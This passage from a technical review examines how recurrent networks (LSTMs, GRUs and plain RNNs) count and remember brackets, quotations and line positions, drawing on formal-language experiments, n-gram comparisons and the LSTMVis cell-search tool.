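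A GRU can't count this way. Because it averages its candidates instead of adding them up, every count has to fit between −1 and 1, and the gates would have to take exact intermediate values. A GRU can learn to count up to a limit it met in training, but Weiss and colleagues argue that it won't generalize far beyond that. An LSTM also loses its one-cell counter if its input gate is tied to its forget gate as i = 1 − f, because it then computes an average too. Korsky and Berwick (2019) prove in *On the Computational Power of RNNs* that GRUs with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and no counter.

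If each cell has a fixed number of bits, an LSTM has only finitely many states and so cannot count without limit, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. The "finite precision" result of Weiss and colleagues makes sense if the numbers can have more bits as the text gets longer. In practice, the LSTM still has a large advantage over the GRU at counting, because a 32-bit floating-point number can count in steps of 1 to about 16.8 million, whereas a GRU has to fit its counts between −1 and 1.

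Weiss and colleagues tested the theory on strings of n a's followed by n b's. They trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten units, on strings with n up to 100. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to n = 256. The GRU began to accept strings with one b too many once n passed 38, well within its training range. On random test strings with n up to about 200 and equal or nearly equal numbers of a's and b's, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%. Plots of the LSTM's cells showed the value of one cell rising through the a's and falling through the b's. The GRU's plots were much harder to read.

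This advantage didn't carry over to predicting real text in 2015. Karpathy and colleagues' best GRU had a test loss of 1.077 on *War and Peace* and 0.829 on the Linux code, against 1.082 and 0.840 for their best LSTM. This is probably because neither text requires counting very high. Lines in the novel end at about 70 characters, and blocks of C seldom nest very deeply.

### Tests on bracket languages

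Strings of a's and b's make a counter rise and fall once, while code makes it rise and fall repeatedly. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) tested this harder case with four artificial languages. Dyck-1 consists of all balanced strings of one kind of bracket, such as `(()())`. Dyck-2 has two kinds, which must be properly nested. Shuffle-2 also has two kinds, but each only needs to balance on its own, so `([)]` is allowed. Shuffle-6 follows the same rule with six kinds. Counters are enough for Dyck-1 and the two shuffles, but Dyck-2 needs a stack.

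At each step, the network had to predict every symbol that could come next. After `([`, for example, the right answer includes both closing brackets in Shuffle-2 but only the square one in Dyck-2. A string counted as correct only if the network was right at every step. Suzgun and colleagues trained on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols (30,000 for Shuffle-6) and tested on 5,000 new strings of the same lengths and 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols. The networks had a single layer of three to eight units, too small to memorize the training strings. The table gives the median percentage of correct strings over ten runs.

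| Language | Test lengths | Plain RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 2–50 | 41.89 | 100 | 100 |
| Dyck-1 | 52–100 | 7.19 | 84.38 | 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | 2–50 | 55.37 | 99.93 | 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | 52–100 | 2.75 | 93.12 | 99.35 |
| Shuffle-6 | 2–50 | 41.38 | 99.81 | 100 |
| Shuffle-6 | 52–100 | 0.15 | 85.14 | 98.14 |
| Dyck-2 | 2–50 | 12.21 | 25.08 | 31.29 |
| Dyck-2 | 52–100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

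The LSTM did almost perfectly wherever counters were enough but failed on Dyck-2. Its cells also looked like counters. In a Shuffle-6 network with eight cells, six cells each rose and fell with the depth of one kind of bracket. An LSTM with a single cell learned Dyck-1 by counting up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one, just as the constructed depth cell does, but with different numbers. Some other cells counted the length of the string so far, much like the line cell in the LSTM trained on *War and Peace*.

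Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) did not reproduce the failure on Dyck-2. In *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, their LSTM scored 99.5% on the same prediction task with strings of up to 50 symbols. They suspect that their more thorough search for good training settings explains the difference. On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, the score dropped to 75.1%. But when they limited nesting to ten levels in both training and testing, the LSTM scored 99.6% at those lengths and 96.0% at 102 to 150 symbols, so depth seems to be a much greater difficulty than length. A small classifier could also predict the depth from the cell state with 100% accuracy, and others could recover the individual open brackets from the hidden state, so this LSTM had something that worked like a stack.

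This is encouraging for code, where nesting is limited, but it also makes correctly closed brackets in generated C weak evidence about the mechanism. Suzgun and colleagues found that even their small LSTM could learn to supply the last closing bracket of a Dyck-2 string perfectly, apparently by some complicated form of counting.

### Learned counters drift

The perfect scores on Dyck-1 stop at 100 symbols. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained ten one-cell LSTMs on the same task and tested them on strings of 1,000 symbols. No LSTM got any string entirely right, and the first mistake came at position 917 on average.

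El-Naggar and colleagues tested how the counters failed on a string of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. Most of the LSTMs went wrong shortly before the end because the count reached zero too early. A forget gate (f) slightly below 1 has this effect because it shrinks the count at each step, and by more when the count is high. With f = 0.999 and steps of exactly 1, a constructed counter reaches only 394 after 500 opening brackets and returns to zero after 332 closing ones, 168 too soon. With f = 0.9999, it reaches zero 24 brackets too soon. They looked for saturated gates in their trained LSTMs and found few.

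The count can also drift because the cell's steps up and down differ in size. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b. After 100 of each, the surplus is 1, about as much as one unmatched a adds. This fits their LSTM's behavior beyond n = 256, where it rejected strings with equal numbers of a's and b's and accepted strings with one extra b.

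Even the simplest counter is hard to train. In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023) worked out the exact conditions under which a linear network with one cell counts perfectly. Networks trained in the standard way generally didn't meet them.

One explanation is that training barely favors an exact counter. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built an LSTM by hand that recognizes strings of n a's followed by n b's, for any n. One of its three cells holds the number of a's minus the number of b's, and weights of 127 or more force the gates fully open or shut. They then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best one, trained on strings with n up to 21, worked up to n = 72 and failed at n =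 73, where its count ran out one b too early.

The two networks had practically the same cross-entropy on the training strings, 0.358, because long strings are rare and a counter's errors on them add almost nothing to the average. The common penalties on large weights made things worse, since large weights keep the gates saturated. The only objective Lan and colleagues found that favoured the exact network adds the length of a compressed description of the weights to the loss, and ordinary gradient training can't optimize it. They could examine only the neighbourhood of a few networks, so a better solution under the usual objectives may exist elsewhere.

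An LSTM can also score well on an easy test without counting reliably. Dave and colleagues trained LSTMs to recognize equal runs of a's, b's and c's on strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Average accuracy was 99.3% when the wrong strings were random, but fell to 74.4% when they were near misses, such as strings with one a too few and one b too many. An LSTM with random, untrained recurrent weights and only a trained output layer did just as well on the near misses, at 74.5%. They found that the cells' counting tended to collapse on long strings, and that tanh(c) flattened out until the output layer could no longer distinguish neighbouring counts.

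Recent comparisons show the same split between switches and counters. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), 19 LSTM runs on a set of fifteen tasks learned their task at the training lengths. Of these, 12 also worked at length 500, all on tasks that need only a fixed number of states, such as parity. Newer designs may do better at counting. In *On Subquadratic Architectures*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) report that the xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM, solved both counting and state-tracking tasks well beyond its training length.

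By this evidence, the quote cell is the most robust of the three, because each flip restores it to full strength. A depth cell has no such correction, and in C code it must also hold its value through long stretches without braces. At f = 0.999, the 0.5 that represents one open brace decays to 0.18 after 1,000 characters. But C code, unlike bracket strings, marks where the count should be zero. A closing brace at the left margin nearly always ends a function, so a network could reset the count there and discard any accumulated error. Plotting the 2015 depth cell's forget gate at those braces would show whether the cell was reset.

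## Do the network's predictions show that it remembers?

A cell can track every quotation in a coloured passage and have no effect on the output, if its output gate stays shut or the later weights on it are zero. We have to look at the predictions to show that the memory is useful. If a network gives a closing bracket a high probability only while a bracket is open, it must have kept some record of the opening one. Researchers had evidence of this kind four years before the first pictures of cells.

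### Brackets in generated text

Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks of 1,500 units on Wikipedia, on the *New York Times* and on machine-learning papers. In these networks, each input character selected its own set of weights for updating the hidden state. Unlike LSTMs, they had no gated memory cells. The networks usually balanced the parentheses and quotes in the text they generated, sometimes over about 30 characters.

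The published sample from the Wikipedia network may mislead, because it was the most intriguing of several. In a more informative test, Sutskever and colleagues gave the network trained on machine-learning papers two strings to continue, "(ABC et al" and "ABC et al". It put the year inside the open bracket after the first, as in "(ABC et al., 2003)", and opened a new bracket after the second, as in "ABC et al. (2003b)". No author called ABC appeared in the training text, so the network could not have copied either continuation. They call the effect extremely robust but give no count.

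The bracket is only ten characters back, well within reach of a long n-gram model. But if "(ABC et al" never appeared in its training data, an n-gram model has to fall back on shorter histories, such as " et al", which leave out the bracket. The test therefore shows that the network could keep track of an open bracket separately from the particular letters that followed it. This ability differs from remembering for a long time, and the two are easy to confuse in the later comparisons with n-gram models.

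Average scores don't measure this ability well either. PAQ, a compression program that mixes the predictions of many context models, had a cross-entropy of 1.51 bits per character on the Wikipedia text, better than the 1.60 of the network trained on the same amount of text. But Sutskever and colleagues found that PAQ did not respond to the bracket before "ABC".

### A parenthesis of 296 characters

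Hermans and Schrauwen studied brackets more closely in *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013). They trained three plain recurrent networks, again without gates, on about 1.4 billion characters of Wikipedia. One had a single layer. The other two had five layers, with only the top layer feeding the output in one and all five feeding it in the other. All three networks had about 4.9 million weights.

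Hermans and Schrauwen took a 296-character parenthesis from the test text and plotted the output of the network in which every layer fed the softmax. The top layer's contribution to the score for ")" rose strongly at the opening bracket, stayed high until the bracket closed, then dropped immediately. The probability of ")" peaked at certain moments inside the phrase and was extremely low outside it. The training sequences were 250 characters long, so the network had never trained on a complete parenthesis of this length. Hermans and Schrauwen concluded that it had learned a nearly stable state for "inside a parenthesis" rather than memorizing phrases of particular lengths.

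This result also surprised one of the referees of *Training and Analysing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*. In the reviews on NeurIPS's page for the paper, the referee notes that people had thought such a network could learn to balance parentheses only through Hessian-free optimization, the more elaborate training method that Sutskever and colleagues used. Hermans and Schrauwen had used ordinary gradient descent. They replied that the length of the training sequences mattered, because with sequences of about ten characters the network could only have learned dependencies within a word.

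They then measured how often the networks closed a bracket when generating text. Each trial began with 100 characters of test text ending in an opening bracket. A network failed if it produced no closing bracket within 500 characters, or if it opened another bracket before closing the first. The failure rates are averages over 2,000 trials.

| Network | Units | Bits per character | Failed to close |
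|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2,119 | 1.610 | 28% |
| Five layers, top layer feeds output | 5 × 727 | 1.541 | 16% |
| Five layers, all feed output | 5 × 706 | 1.557 | 12% |

The network with the best average score was not the best at closing brackets. With 2,000 trials per network, a gap of four percentage points is too large to be chance. However, the failure rates are weak evidence about long memory, because each network set the length of its own parentheses. A network that closed every bracket after one word would have passed every trial.

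The failures on real text are more revealing. When a parenthesis contained several sentences, the probability of ")" fell at the first full stop, as if no bracket had been opened. Full stops in abbreviations such as "e.g." did not have this effect. When a sentence began with an opening bracket, the probability of ")" never rose. The networks also failed on nested parentheses, perhaps because these are rare in Wikipedia.

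So the memory was closer to "this sentence has an open parenthesis" than to a record of every open bracket. Full stops inside parentheses are unusual, so forgetting the parenthesis there adds little to the average prediction error. But a cell that also forgot at full stops would look like a perfect bracket detector in most coloured passages, and the flaw would show only in a passage with a full stop inside parentheses.

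Hermans and Schrauwen also tested memory without using brackets. They replaced 100 characters of context with text from elsewhere, then measured how much worse the predictions were once the correct text resumed. Averaged over 50,000 cases, the five-layer networks took longer to recover than the single-layer one, so their predictions drew on a longer stretch of context.

### A thousand characters after a double bracket

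In *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures*, Krause (2015) tried to find the limit of this kind of memory. His network combined an LSTM with the character-dependent weights of Sutskever and colleagues. It had about 21 million weights, and he trained it on Wikipedia in sequences of 1,000 characters.

When it generated text freely, the network nearly always closed a Wikipedia link soon after the opening `[[`, so Krause gave it `[[` and let it generate only letters and spaces for 1,000 steps. At each step, he recorded the ratio of the network's probability for `]` to its probability for `[`. This ratio should be high while a link is open, because a link nearly always closes before another bracket opens. He did the same starting from "Th", which opens nothing. Averaged over ten runs from each starting text, the ratio was much higher after `[[` than after "Th" for all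 1,000 steps, with no sign of decay.

This memory is far longer than in the earlier tests, and Krause had a control. But the network generated the letters that followed, so they differed between the two conditions. Text generated inside a link may look like an article title, and the last few words would then be enough to suggest that a link is open. Feeding the network the same 1,000 letters after both openings would rule this out. The test was also easy for a memory cell because it left out all the punctuation that might cause a reset, including the full stops that made Hermans and Schrauwen's networks forget.

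### The LSTM against a 20-character window

Karpathy and colleagues compared their networks with n-gram models trained on the same text. The n-gram models used Kneser-Ney smoothing, a standard method that mixes in predictions from shorter histories when a long one is rare. The table gives the cross-entropy on the test text.

| Preceding characters | *War and Peace* | Linux code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.399 | 2.702 |
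| 3 | 1.521 | 1.440 |
| 5 | 1.232 | 1.097 |
| 7 | 1.194 | 0.982 |
| 9 | 1.194 | 0.933 |
| 20 | 1.195 | 0.889 |
| Best LSTM | 1.082 | 0.840 |

The summary in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* compares the best recurrent network's test loss with the 20-gram model's, giving 1.077 against 1.195 on *War and Peace* and 0.84 against 0.889 on Linux. The 1.077 comes from a GRU and the 0.84 from an LSTM, but this makes little difference because both kinds of network beat the 20-gram model on both texts. The LSTM's typical probability for the right character was about 12% higher than the 20-gram model's on *War and Peace* and 5% higher on Linux. The 20-gram model took up 3 GB, and the largest recurrent network took up 11 MB.

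Memory may not explain all of this gap. On *War and Peace*, the n-gram model stopped improving at seven characters. The eighth character surely carries some information, but a novel of three million characters is too short for most eight-character histories to recur. A neural network can treat similar histories alike, as in the "ABC" test, and so predict better from the same 20 characters. Also, Kneser-Ney smoothing was designed for words and may not be the best choice for characters.

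The natural control is a neural network with a fixed window. Karpathy and colleagues trained some, but only with windows of at most six characters, because longer ones overfitted. On Linux, the loss rose from 1.256 with five characters to 1.376 with six, compared with 1.027 for the n-gram model. Their study therefore has no good neural model limited to 20 characters, which we would need to separate the benefit of longer memory from that of better generalization.

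In *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (2019), Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues beat recurrent networks with a 64-layer transformer that saw only a fixed stretch of context. They point out that people commonly attributed the success of recurrent character models to long memory. Their result shows that a good score doesn't require a memory carried forward indefinitely. It doesn't show that distant text is useless, since a fixed stretch can still be long.

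Long memory also has little effect on the average score. According to *Decoupling Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks With Locally Computable Losses* (2019), many researchers have found that the number of steps the error signal travels back hardly affects a character-level model's final score. Short-range patterns dominate the score because most characters are letters in the middle of words. We need to look for evidence of memory in the few characters that depend on it.

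### Which characters gain

For each character, Karpathy and colleagues computed the mean probability that each model gave it when it was the correct next character. On the Linux code, the ten characters on which the LSTM had the largest advantage over the 20-gram model were `@`, `=`, `;`, `}`, tab, `)`, `{`, `]`, `:` and the space. On *War and Peace*, its advantage was largest on the carriage return, which marks the end of a line, followed by the space and the quotation mark. The 20-gram model did better mainly on capital letters and digits. Many of these characters are rare, and remembering an exact string, such as a name, may help predict them.

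This pattern is much better evidence of memory than the average loss, because line breaks and brackets depend on something further back, such as the previous line break or an opening bracket. If the LSTM were only better at using the last 20 characters, there would be no particular reason for its advantage to be largest on these characters. Karpathy and colleagues note that their line-position cell seems well suited to predicting the carriage return.

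The space is a less obvious case, because the letters of a word are usually enough to show that it has ended. But in this file, either a space or a line break follows every word ending. A model that doesn't track its position in the line has to give a line break some probability even at endings where none is due, which lowers the probability it gives the space. A single memory of line position could therefore improve the predictions of both characters.

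We can roughly estimate how much tracking line position lowers the LSTM's loss. A line of 70 characters has about twelve word endings. At the first three or four, the last line break is still within the 20-gram model's context, so the model can rule out another. Its context doesn't show which of the remaining eight or nine ends the line. Having that information would lower the loss by about 3.1 units per line, or 0.04 per character. The total gap between the 20-gram model and the LSTM is 0.11 per character. The real reduction is probably smaller than 0.04, because the position of the break also depends on the length of the next word, which isn't yet in the LSTM's input. Line position therefore probably accounts for a substantial part of the gap, but not most of it.

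Some of the other gains are harder to interpret. The quotation mark's average probably covers both opening and closing marks, and only closing marks depend directly on an earlier mark. In C, the last few characters are often enough to predict a semicolon. Separating the results for each symbol by its role in the text would have made the comparison stronger.

### Closing braces by distance

Karpathy and colleagues broke down the results for one symbol, the closing brace in the Linux code, by its distance from the matching opening brace. They compared the mean probability that the LSTM and the 20-gram model gave to "}" in each distance range, from under 10 characters to between 300 and 400.

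When the braces were less than 20 characters apart, the LSTM had little advantage over the 20-gram model, whose context also included the opening brace. The advantage grew markedly up to a distance of about 60 characters. Versions of the paper differ on longer distances, describing the advantage as either roughly constant or slowly declining.

Once the opening brace is outside its context, the 20-gram model should predict "}" about equally well at any distance. If the LSTM's advantage is also constant, the LSTM predicts a closing brace about as well after 300 characters as after 60, which would be a sign of stable memory. A slow decline in the advantage would mean that the LSTM gradually forgets. Karpathy and colleagues nevertheless take even the constant advantage as a hint that the LSTM may have trouble keeping track of braces beyond about 60 characters.

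The LSTM may not have needed to remember the opening brace at all, because the indentation contains almost the same information:

```
        if (ready) {
                start_the_device_and_wait(dev);
        }
```

After the second line, the indentation drops by one level, which makes a closing brace very likely. The 20-gram model's context includes the new indentation but not the start of the second line, which is more than 30 characters back, so the model can't detect the change. An LSTM that stores the previous line's indentation can. If the block had twenty lines, the opening brace would be hundreds of characters away, but the previous line's indentation would still be only one line back.

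This could also explain why the advantage stops growing at about 60 characters, roughly the length of a long line of code. The closing-brace test is therefore good evidence of memory beyond 20 characters, but weaker evidence that the network remembers an opening brace for hundreds of characters. Running the same test on code without indentation would show whether the network remembers the brace or relies on the indentation.

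### Cutting the context

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) tested a trained word-level LSTM with its full context and then with only the most recent words. Because they used the same network both times, any loss in accuracy had to come from the missing context. Comparing the network with a different kind of model would have left doubts about what else differed between them.

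Perplexity rose by only about 1% when the network had just the previous 150 words of context in Penn Treebank text, or the previous 250 in a Wikipedia collection. Its predictions got steadily worse with less context than that, so it was using about 200 words on average. Changing the number of backpropagation steps in training did not affect this. Distant text helped the network predict nouns and verbs, but the previous ten words were enough for determiners such as "the".

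The network used distant words much less precisely than recent ones. Khandelwal and colleagues could shuffle all the words more than 50 back without affecting the predictions, but replacing those words with random text made the predictions worse. The LSTM seemed to retain the topic of the distant text but not its order. A quote cell, by contrast, has to store one exact fact until a particular character changes it. The two findings are compatible because closing marks are too rare to have much influence on an average over all words.

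Nobody appears to have run this experiment on the 2015 networks. It would compare the probability of the closing quotation mark when the text starts just before the opening mark and when it starts just after it. The network and nearly all of the text would be the same in both cases.

### Short patterns come first

Karpathy and colleagues also followed a three-layer LSTM through its first three epochs, or passes over the training text. At intervals, they measured how far its predictions differed from those of trained networks whose input was a fixed window of one, two, three or four characters. They used a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities. The LSTM first resembled the one-character network, then the two-, three- and four-character networks in turn. The researchers concluded that the LSTM "grows" its competence from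 shorter to longer dependencies.

This fits their hypothesis that the quote cell learned short quotations before long ones, but it covers only the first four characters of a range that extends to 230. It may also have little to do with how an LSTM stores information. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same progression with words in transformers, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). Across more than 1,400 snapshots from training, the models' predictions at first correlated most strongly with the frequencies of single words, then with those of two-word sequences, and so on up to five words.

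A transformer can directly access any earlier word in its context from the start of training, so its memory doesn't have to grow. The order more likely reflects the text, in which short patterns recur more often and so are easier to learn. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports the first two stages in several kinds of network and likewise suggests they may result from the prediction task itself.

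### The errors that remain

Karpathy and colleagues analyzed errors only on *War and Peace*. They counted a character as an error when the model gave it a probability below 0.5. By this strict standard, the best LSTM made about 140,000 errors on 330,000 characters, or 42%. They then applied "oracles" one at a time, each an idealized corrector that removes every error of one type.

| Errors removed, in order | Share of the total |
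|---|---|
| An n-gram model with 1 to 9 characters of context gets it right | 18% |
| The word, or part of a longer one, appeared recently | 6% |
| The word is rare in the training text | 9% |
| The character follows a space, quotation mark or newline | 37% |
| Everything else, including punctuation | 30% |

The 18% is surprising because the network had access to the whole preceding text, and these errors could have been avoided with nine characters or fewer. The estimate is generous, though, because an error counted as avoidable if any one of nine n-gram models got it right, and some will be right by luck. Each error type's share also depends on the order in which the types are considered, since an error that fits several types counts only towards the first.

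The 6% shows a limit of the LSTM's memory. If the network failed to predict the letters of "Mary" the first time the name appeared, it nearly always failed in the same way the second time, even a few words later. It could track whether a quotation was open, which requires only one stored value. But it didn't retain the spelling of a word it had just read, which requires storing a sequence of letters and recalling them at the right moment.

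Karpathy and colleagues repeated the analysis with an LSTM of about 50,000 weights, 26 times smaller than the large one. It made 184,000 errors, about 44,000 more. Of the errors that the large network avoided, 81% were of the type that short-context models can fix. The other types hardly changed. The extra size therefore mostly improved local prediction, such as spelling.

The larger network may still have had better long-range memory, because none of the error types isolates line breaks or closing quotation marks. The small network may also have already tracked line length and open quotations. Recording whether a quotation is open takes little capacity, and 64 cells per layer may be plenty. Looking for a quote cell in the small network would have been a simple way to find out.

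### From the network to a cell

The per-character gains and the closing-brace test together are good evidence that the 2015 LSTMs used information from more than 20 characters back, but they don't show where the networks stored it. Hermans and Schrauwen's network, which had no gates, could keep track of a parenthesis for 296 characters, so good bracket predictions alone are not evidence of a dedicated LSTM cell. The information could equally be spread over hundreds of coordinates.

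Hermans and Schrauwen came closer to locating the memory when they split the score for ")" into the contributions of the five layers. The score can also be split by cell in the top layer of an LSTM, because each character's score is a sum over cells of the hidden value times an output weight. For a quote cell in that layer, this product would show how much the cell directly adds to the score of the closing mark at each step. Karpathy and colleagues don't report it for any cell. It would also not include a cell's effects through the gates of other cells or through the layers above, which have to be measured by ablation.

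## How does LSTMVis search for such cells?

Finding a cell worth ablating by colouring text one cell at a time is slow. The best *War and Peace* network had about 700 cells, so at half a minute per cell, checking them all on a single page of text takes about six hours. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) lists some shortcuts, such as looking only at cells that are often saturated or whose values vary unusually much or little. These leave fewer cells to check, but the criteria are unrelated to the property the researcher is looking for.

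In LSTMVis, the user marks a stretch of text, and the program lists the cells that are active there. It then searches a large text for other places where the same cells are active. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues first described the tool in *Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) and released it that June with its source code and a public website. The final version of the paper appeared in a visualization journal as *LSTMVis* (2018).

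### Selecting cells

The main screen shows the text along the horizontal axis and plots a line for each cell. The line's height is the cell's value after each character or word. Height is easier to read than colour. For example, a cell that tracks line length by slowly declining appears as a slope. The program can plot c, h or the gates, and Strobelt and colleagues found c the easiest to work with.

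With hundreds of cells, the lines are hard to tell apart. To narrow down the cells, the user selects a stretch of text and sets a threshold. LSTMVis then keeps only the cells whose values are at or above the threshold at every step of the stretch. The user can also require the cells to be below the threshold just before the stretch, just after it, or both.

In an invented example, the text is `he said "Go on"`. The user marks `"Go` with a threshold of 0.5, and the cells must be off just before the marked text.

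| Cell | Space before | `"` | `G` | `o` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Selected |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Selected |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Selected |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Rejected, already on before |
| E | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Rejected, drops at `G` |
| F | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | Rejected, below 0.5 |

Cell F tracks quotations as well as cell A does, but with the opposite sign. The rule misses F because it counts a cell as "on" only when its activation is high. To find F, the user would have to select text outside quotations that ends just before an opening quotation mark, and require the cells to be off just after the selection.

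The condition on the character before the stretch excludes many cells that are on by chance. Suppose that each of 650 cells is on 10% of the time, in runs that average ten characters, and that none of them has anything to do with quotations. About 43 of them would be on throughout a given five-character stretch, but only about four of those would also have been off just before it. A selection from a single place in the text can therefore easily include cells that meet the conditions by chance.

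### Matching other stretches

The second half of the screen helps to rule out such cells. For each candidate stretch elsewhere in the text, the program collects the cells that are on throughout and meet the same conditions before and after it. It ranks the candidates by how many of the selected cells they share and shows the user the top 50. Ties go to the candidate with fewer extra cells, and any that remain are settled by the length of the stretch.

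Here are three candidates for the selection A, B and C:

| Candidate | Cells on throughout | Selected cells | Extra cells | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"No` | A, B, C, G | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| `"We` | A, B, C, G, H | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| `(see` | B, C | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The candidate `(see` has no extra cells but comes last because LSTMVis ranks candidates first by the number of shared cells. It also suggests that B and C may respond to more than quotations. The user could remove B and C from the selection one at a time to see how the matches change.

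The matches can differ in length from the marked stretch. A cell is listed for a candidate only if it is on throughout, so making the candidate longer can only remove cells from its list. As long as the selected cells stay on, a longer candidate shares just as many of them and has no more extra cells, so the search favours stretches that continue until a selected cell switches off. If the user marks three characters and selects only cell A, the best matches should be whole quotations.

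The program first discards stretches of text in which too few of the selected cells are on, because scoring every stretch would take too long on texts of more than a million words. It can do this quickly because it stores when each cell switches on and off. Users can also load labels for the text, such as parts of speech, and the program displays these next to the matches.

Fifty matches from all over a text are much better evidence than one coloured passage. If all 50 are quotations, the selected cells probably don't match quotations by chance. But the list shows only the 50 best matches, so it leaves out any quotation during which the cells stayed off. A cell that was on in only a tenth of the quotations in *War and Peace* could fill the list with quotations. The user still needs a score over the whole text to find out how often the cell is wrong.

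### Switches and counters under a threshold

A threshold suits a quote cell, which has only two levels. It hides part of what a line cell or a depth cell does.

The subtracting line cell constructed earlier starts at 1 on the newline and loses 0.0126 with each character. With a threshold of 0.5, it is on for the first 40 characters of every line, counting the newline. The match list would show 50 line beginnings, and the user might conclude that the cell detects the beginning of a line. The user can easily check this by moving the threshold. At 0.7, the line cell's matches shrink to 24 characters, while a quote cell's matches stay the same length. The main plot would also show the line cell's steady decline, if the user can pick out its curve.

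The constructed depth cell adds 0.5 for each open brace, so a threshold of 0.75 finds the text inside two or more braces. No single threshold can pick out text inside exactly two. The user would have to compare the matches at several thresholds or read the levels off the plot.

### A test on nested parentheses

Strobelt and colleagues first tried the tool on an artificial language with parentheses and the digits 0 to 4. Parentheses must match and can nest at most four deep, and each digit must equal the nesting level at its position, as in `0(1(2(3(4)3)))`. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 cells to predict the next symbol.

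Even the full plot was fairly orderly, with most changes at parentheses. The next step was to mark an opening parenthesis followed by a 4. Several cells were on throughout this stretch, and the same cells were on in other fourth-level stretches nearby, including an empty pair of parentheses and one with three 4s. LSTMVis presents this as a proof of concept that confirmed earlier findings about counting in recurrent networks.

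This example shows that the selection works, but it gives less evidence about how the cells represent nesting. Four is the deepest level the language allows, so "at level four" and "at level four or deeper" mean the same thing. The selection would therefore find both a cell that counts parentheses and a cell that switches on only at level four. Marking a stretch at level two would have distinguished them, because the counting cell would stay on at levels three and four.

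The digits are also a problem because they reveal the nesting level. After a 3, the next opening parenthesis leads to level four, so the network can identify that level without counting. Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBase*, ran into this when they used the same language to test their own tool. They trained a network of 16 units and added a term to the loss that pushed four of the units to signal level four. To check the result, they replaced a 4 in the text with another digit, which keeps the nesting level the same, or with an opening parenthesis, which changes it. A unit that tracks the level should respond very differently to the two replacements. The four units responded about equally, so they had probably learned to recognize the character 4.

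This mistake is less likely in the LSTMVis test. The marked stretch began at the opening parenthesis, before the 4, where a cell that only detects the digit would have been off. The empty pair of parentheses contains no 4, so the cells that stayed on through it must have used something else, though that could have been an earlier 3 rather than a count.

### A test on noun and verb phrases

In the second test, Strobelt and colleagues trained a word-level LSTM with two layers of 650 cells on English text from the Penn Treebank. Linguists have marked where each noun phrase and verb phrase begins and ends in part of this text. The network was not trained on these labels, which LSTMVis only displayed beside the matches.

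In one example, the user marks "a very marked improvement" and requires the cells to switch off at its last word. The matches shown are all noun phrases, although they start with different words and vary in length. In another, the user marks "has invited" with no condition on what follows, and the matches are the beginnings of various verb phrases. Strobelt and colleagues write that they often found that selecting a noun phrase led almost entirely to other noun phrases.

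The LSTMVis researchers checked the pattern outside the tool rather than treating the match lists as proof. For every multi-word noun phrase and verb phrase, they recorded which cells were on throughout, giving each phrase a list of zeros and ones with one entry per cell. They plotted each phrase as a point on a plane using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which such lists vary most. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into largely separate regions.

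This follow-up addresses the worst weakness of the match list because it includes every phrase, not just the 50 best. It shows that the on-off patterns differ between the two kinds of phrase, but not that the network represents phrases. Noun phrases and verb phrases contain different words, so a network that only stored the last few words would also produce different patterns. One could test this by plotting the same phrases with an untrained network, or by comparing phrases that use the same word in different roles, such as "the visit" and "will visit".

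Sellam and colleagues compared a different network, trained to translate English into German, with an untrained copy. Some individual cells in the trained network correlated strongly with grammatical labels, but none in the untrained copy did. Such patterns are therefore less likely to come from the architecture alone, although training may still have taught the cells to recognize particular words.

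### A test on chords

Strobelt and colleagues also trained an LSTM to predict the next chord in rock and pop songs, using about 219,000 chords. Single cells were often interpretable in this model, but rarely in models trained on text.

Pop songs reuse a small number of chord sequences. Musicians number chords by the note of the scale they start from, and one very common sequence is I–V–vi–IV. One cell switched on at the start of this sequence and stayed on until it resolved, in several variants of different lengths. Other cells did the same for I–vi–IV–V, a sequence typical of the 1950s, and for the opening of Pachelbel's Canon. The network received the songs' original chord names, such as C or G, rather than these numerals.

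These cells behave much like the quote cell. Strobelt and colleagues attribute the difference from ordinary text to the songs' more regular long-term structure. That would also fit the 2015 results, since quotations, line breaks and brackets are among the most regular parts of a text. But the published examples are three sequences chosen because a cell matched them, so they have the same selection problem as the 2015 pictures.

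### Limits and use

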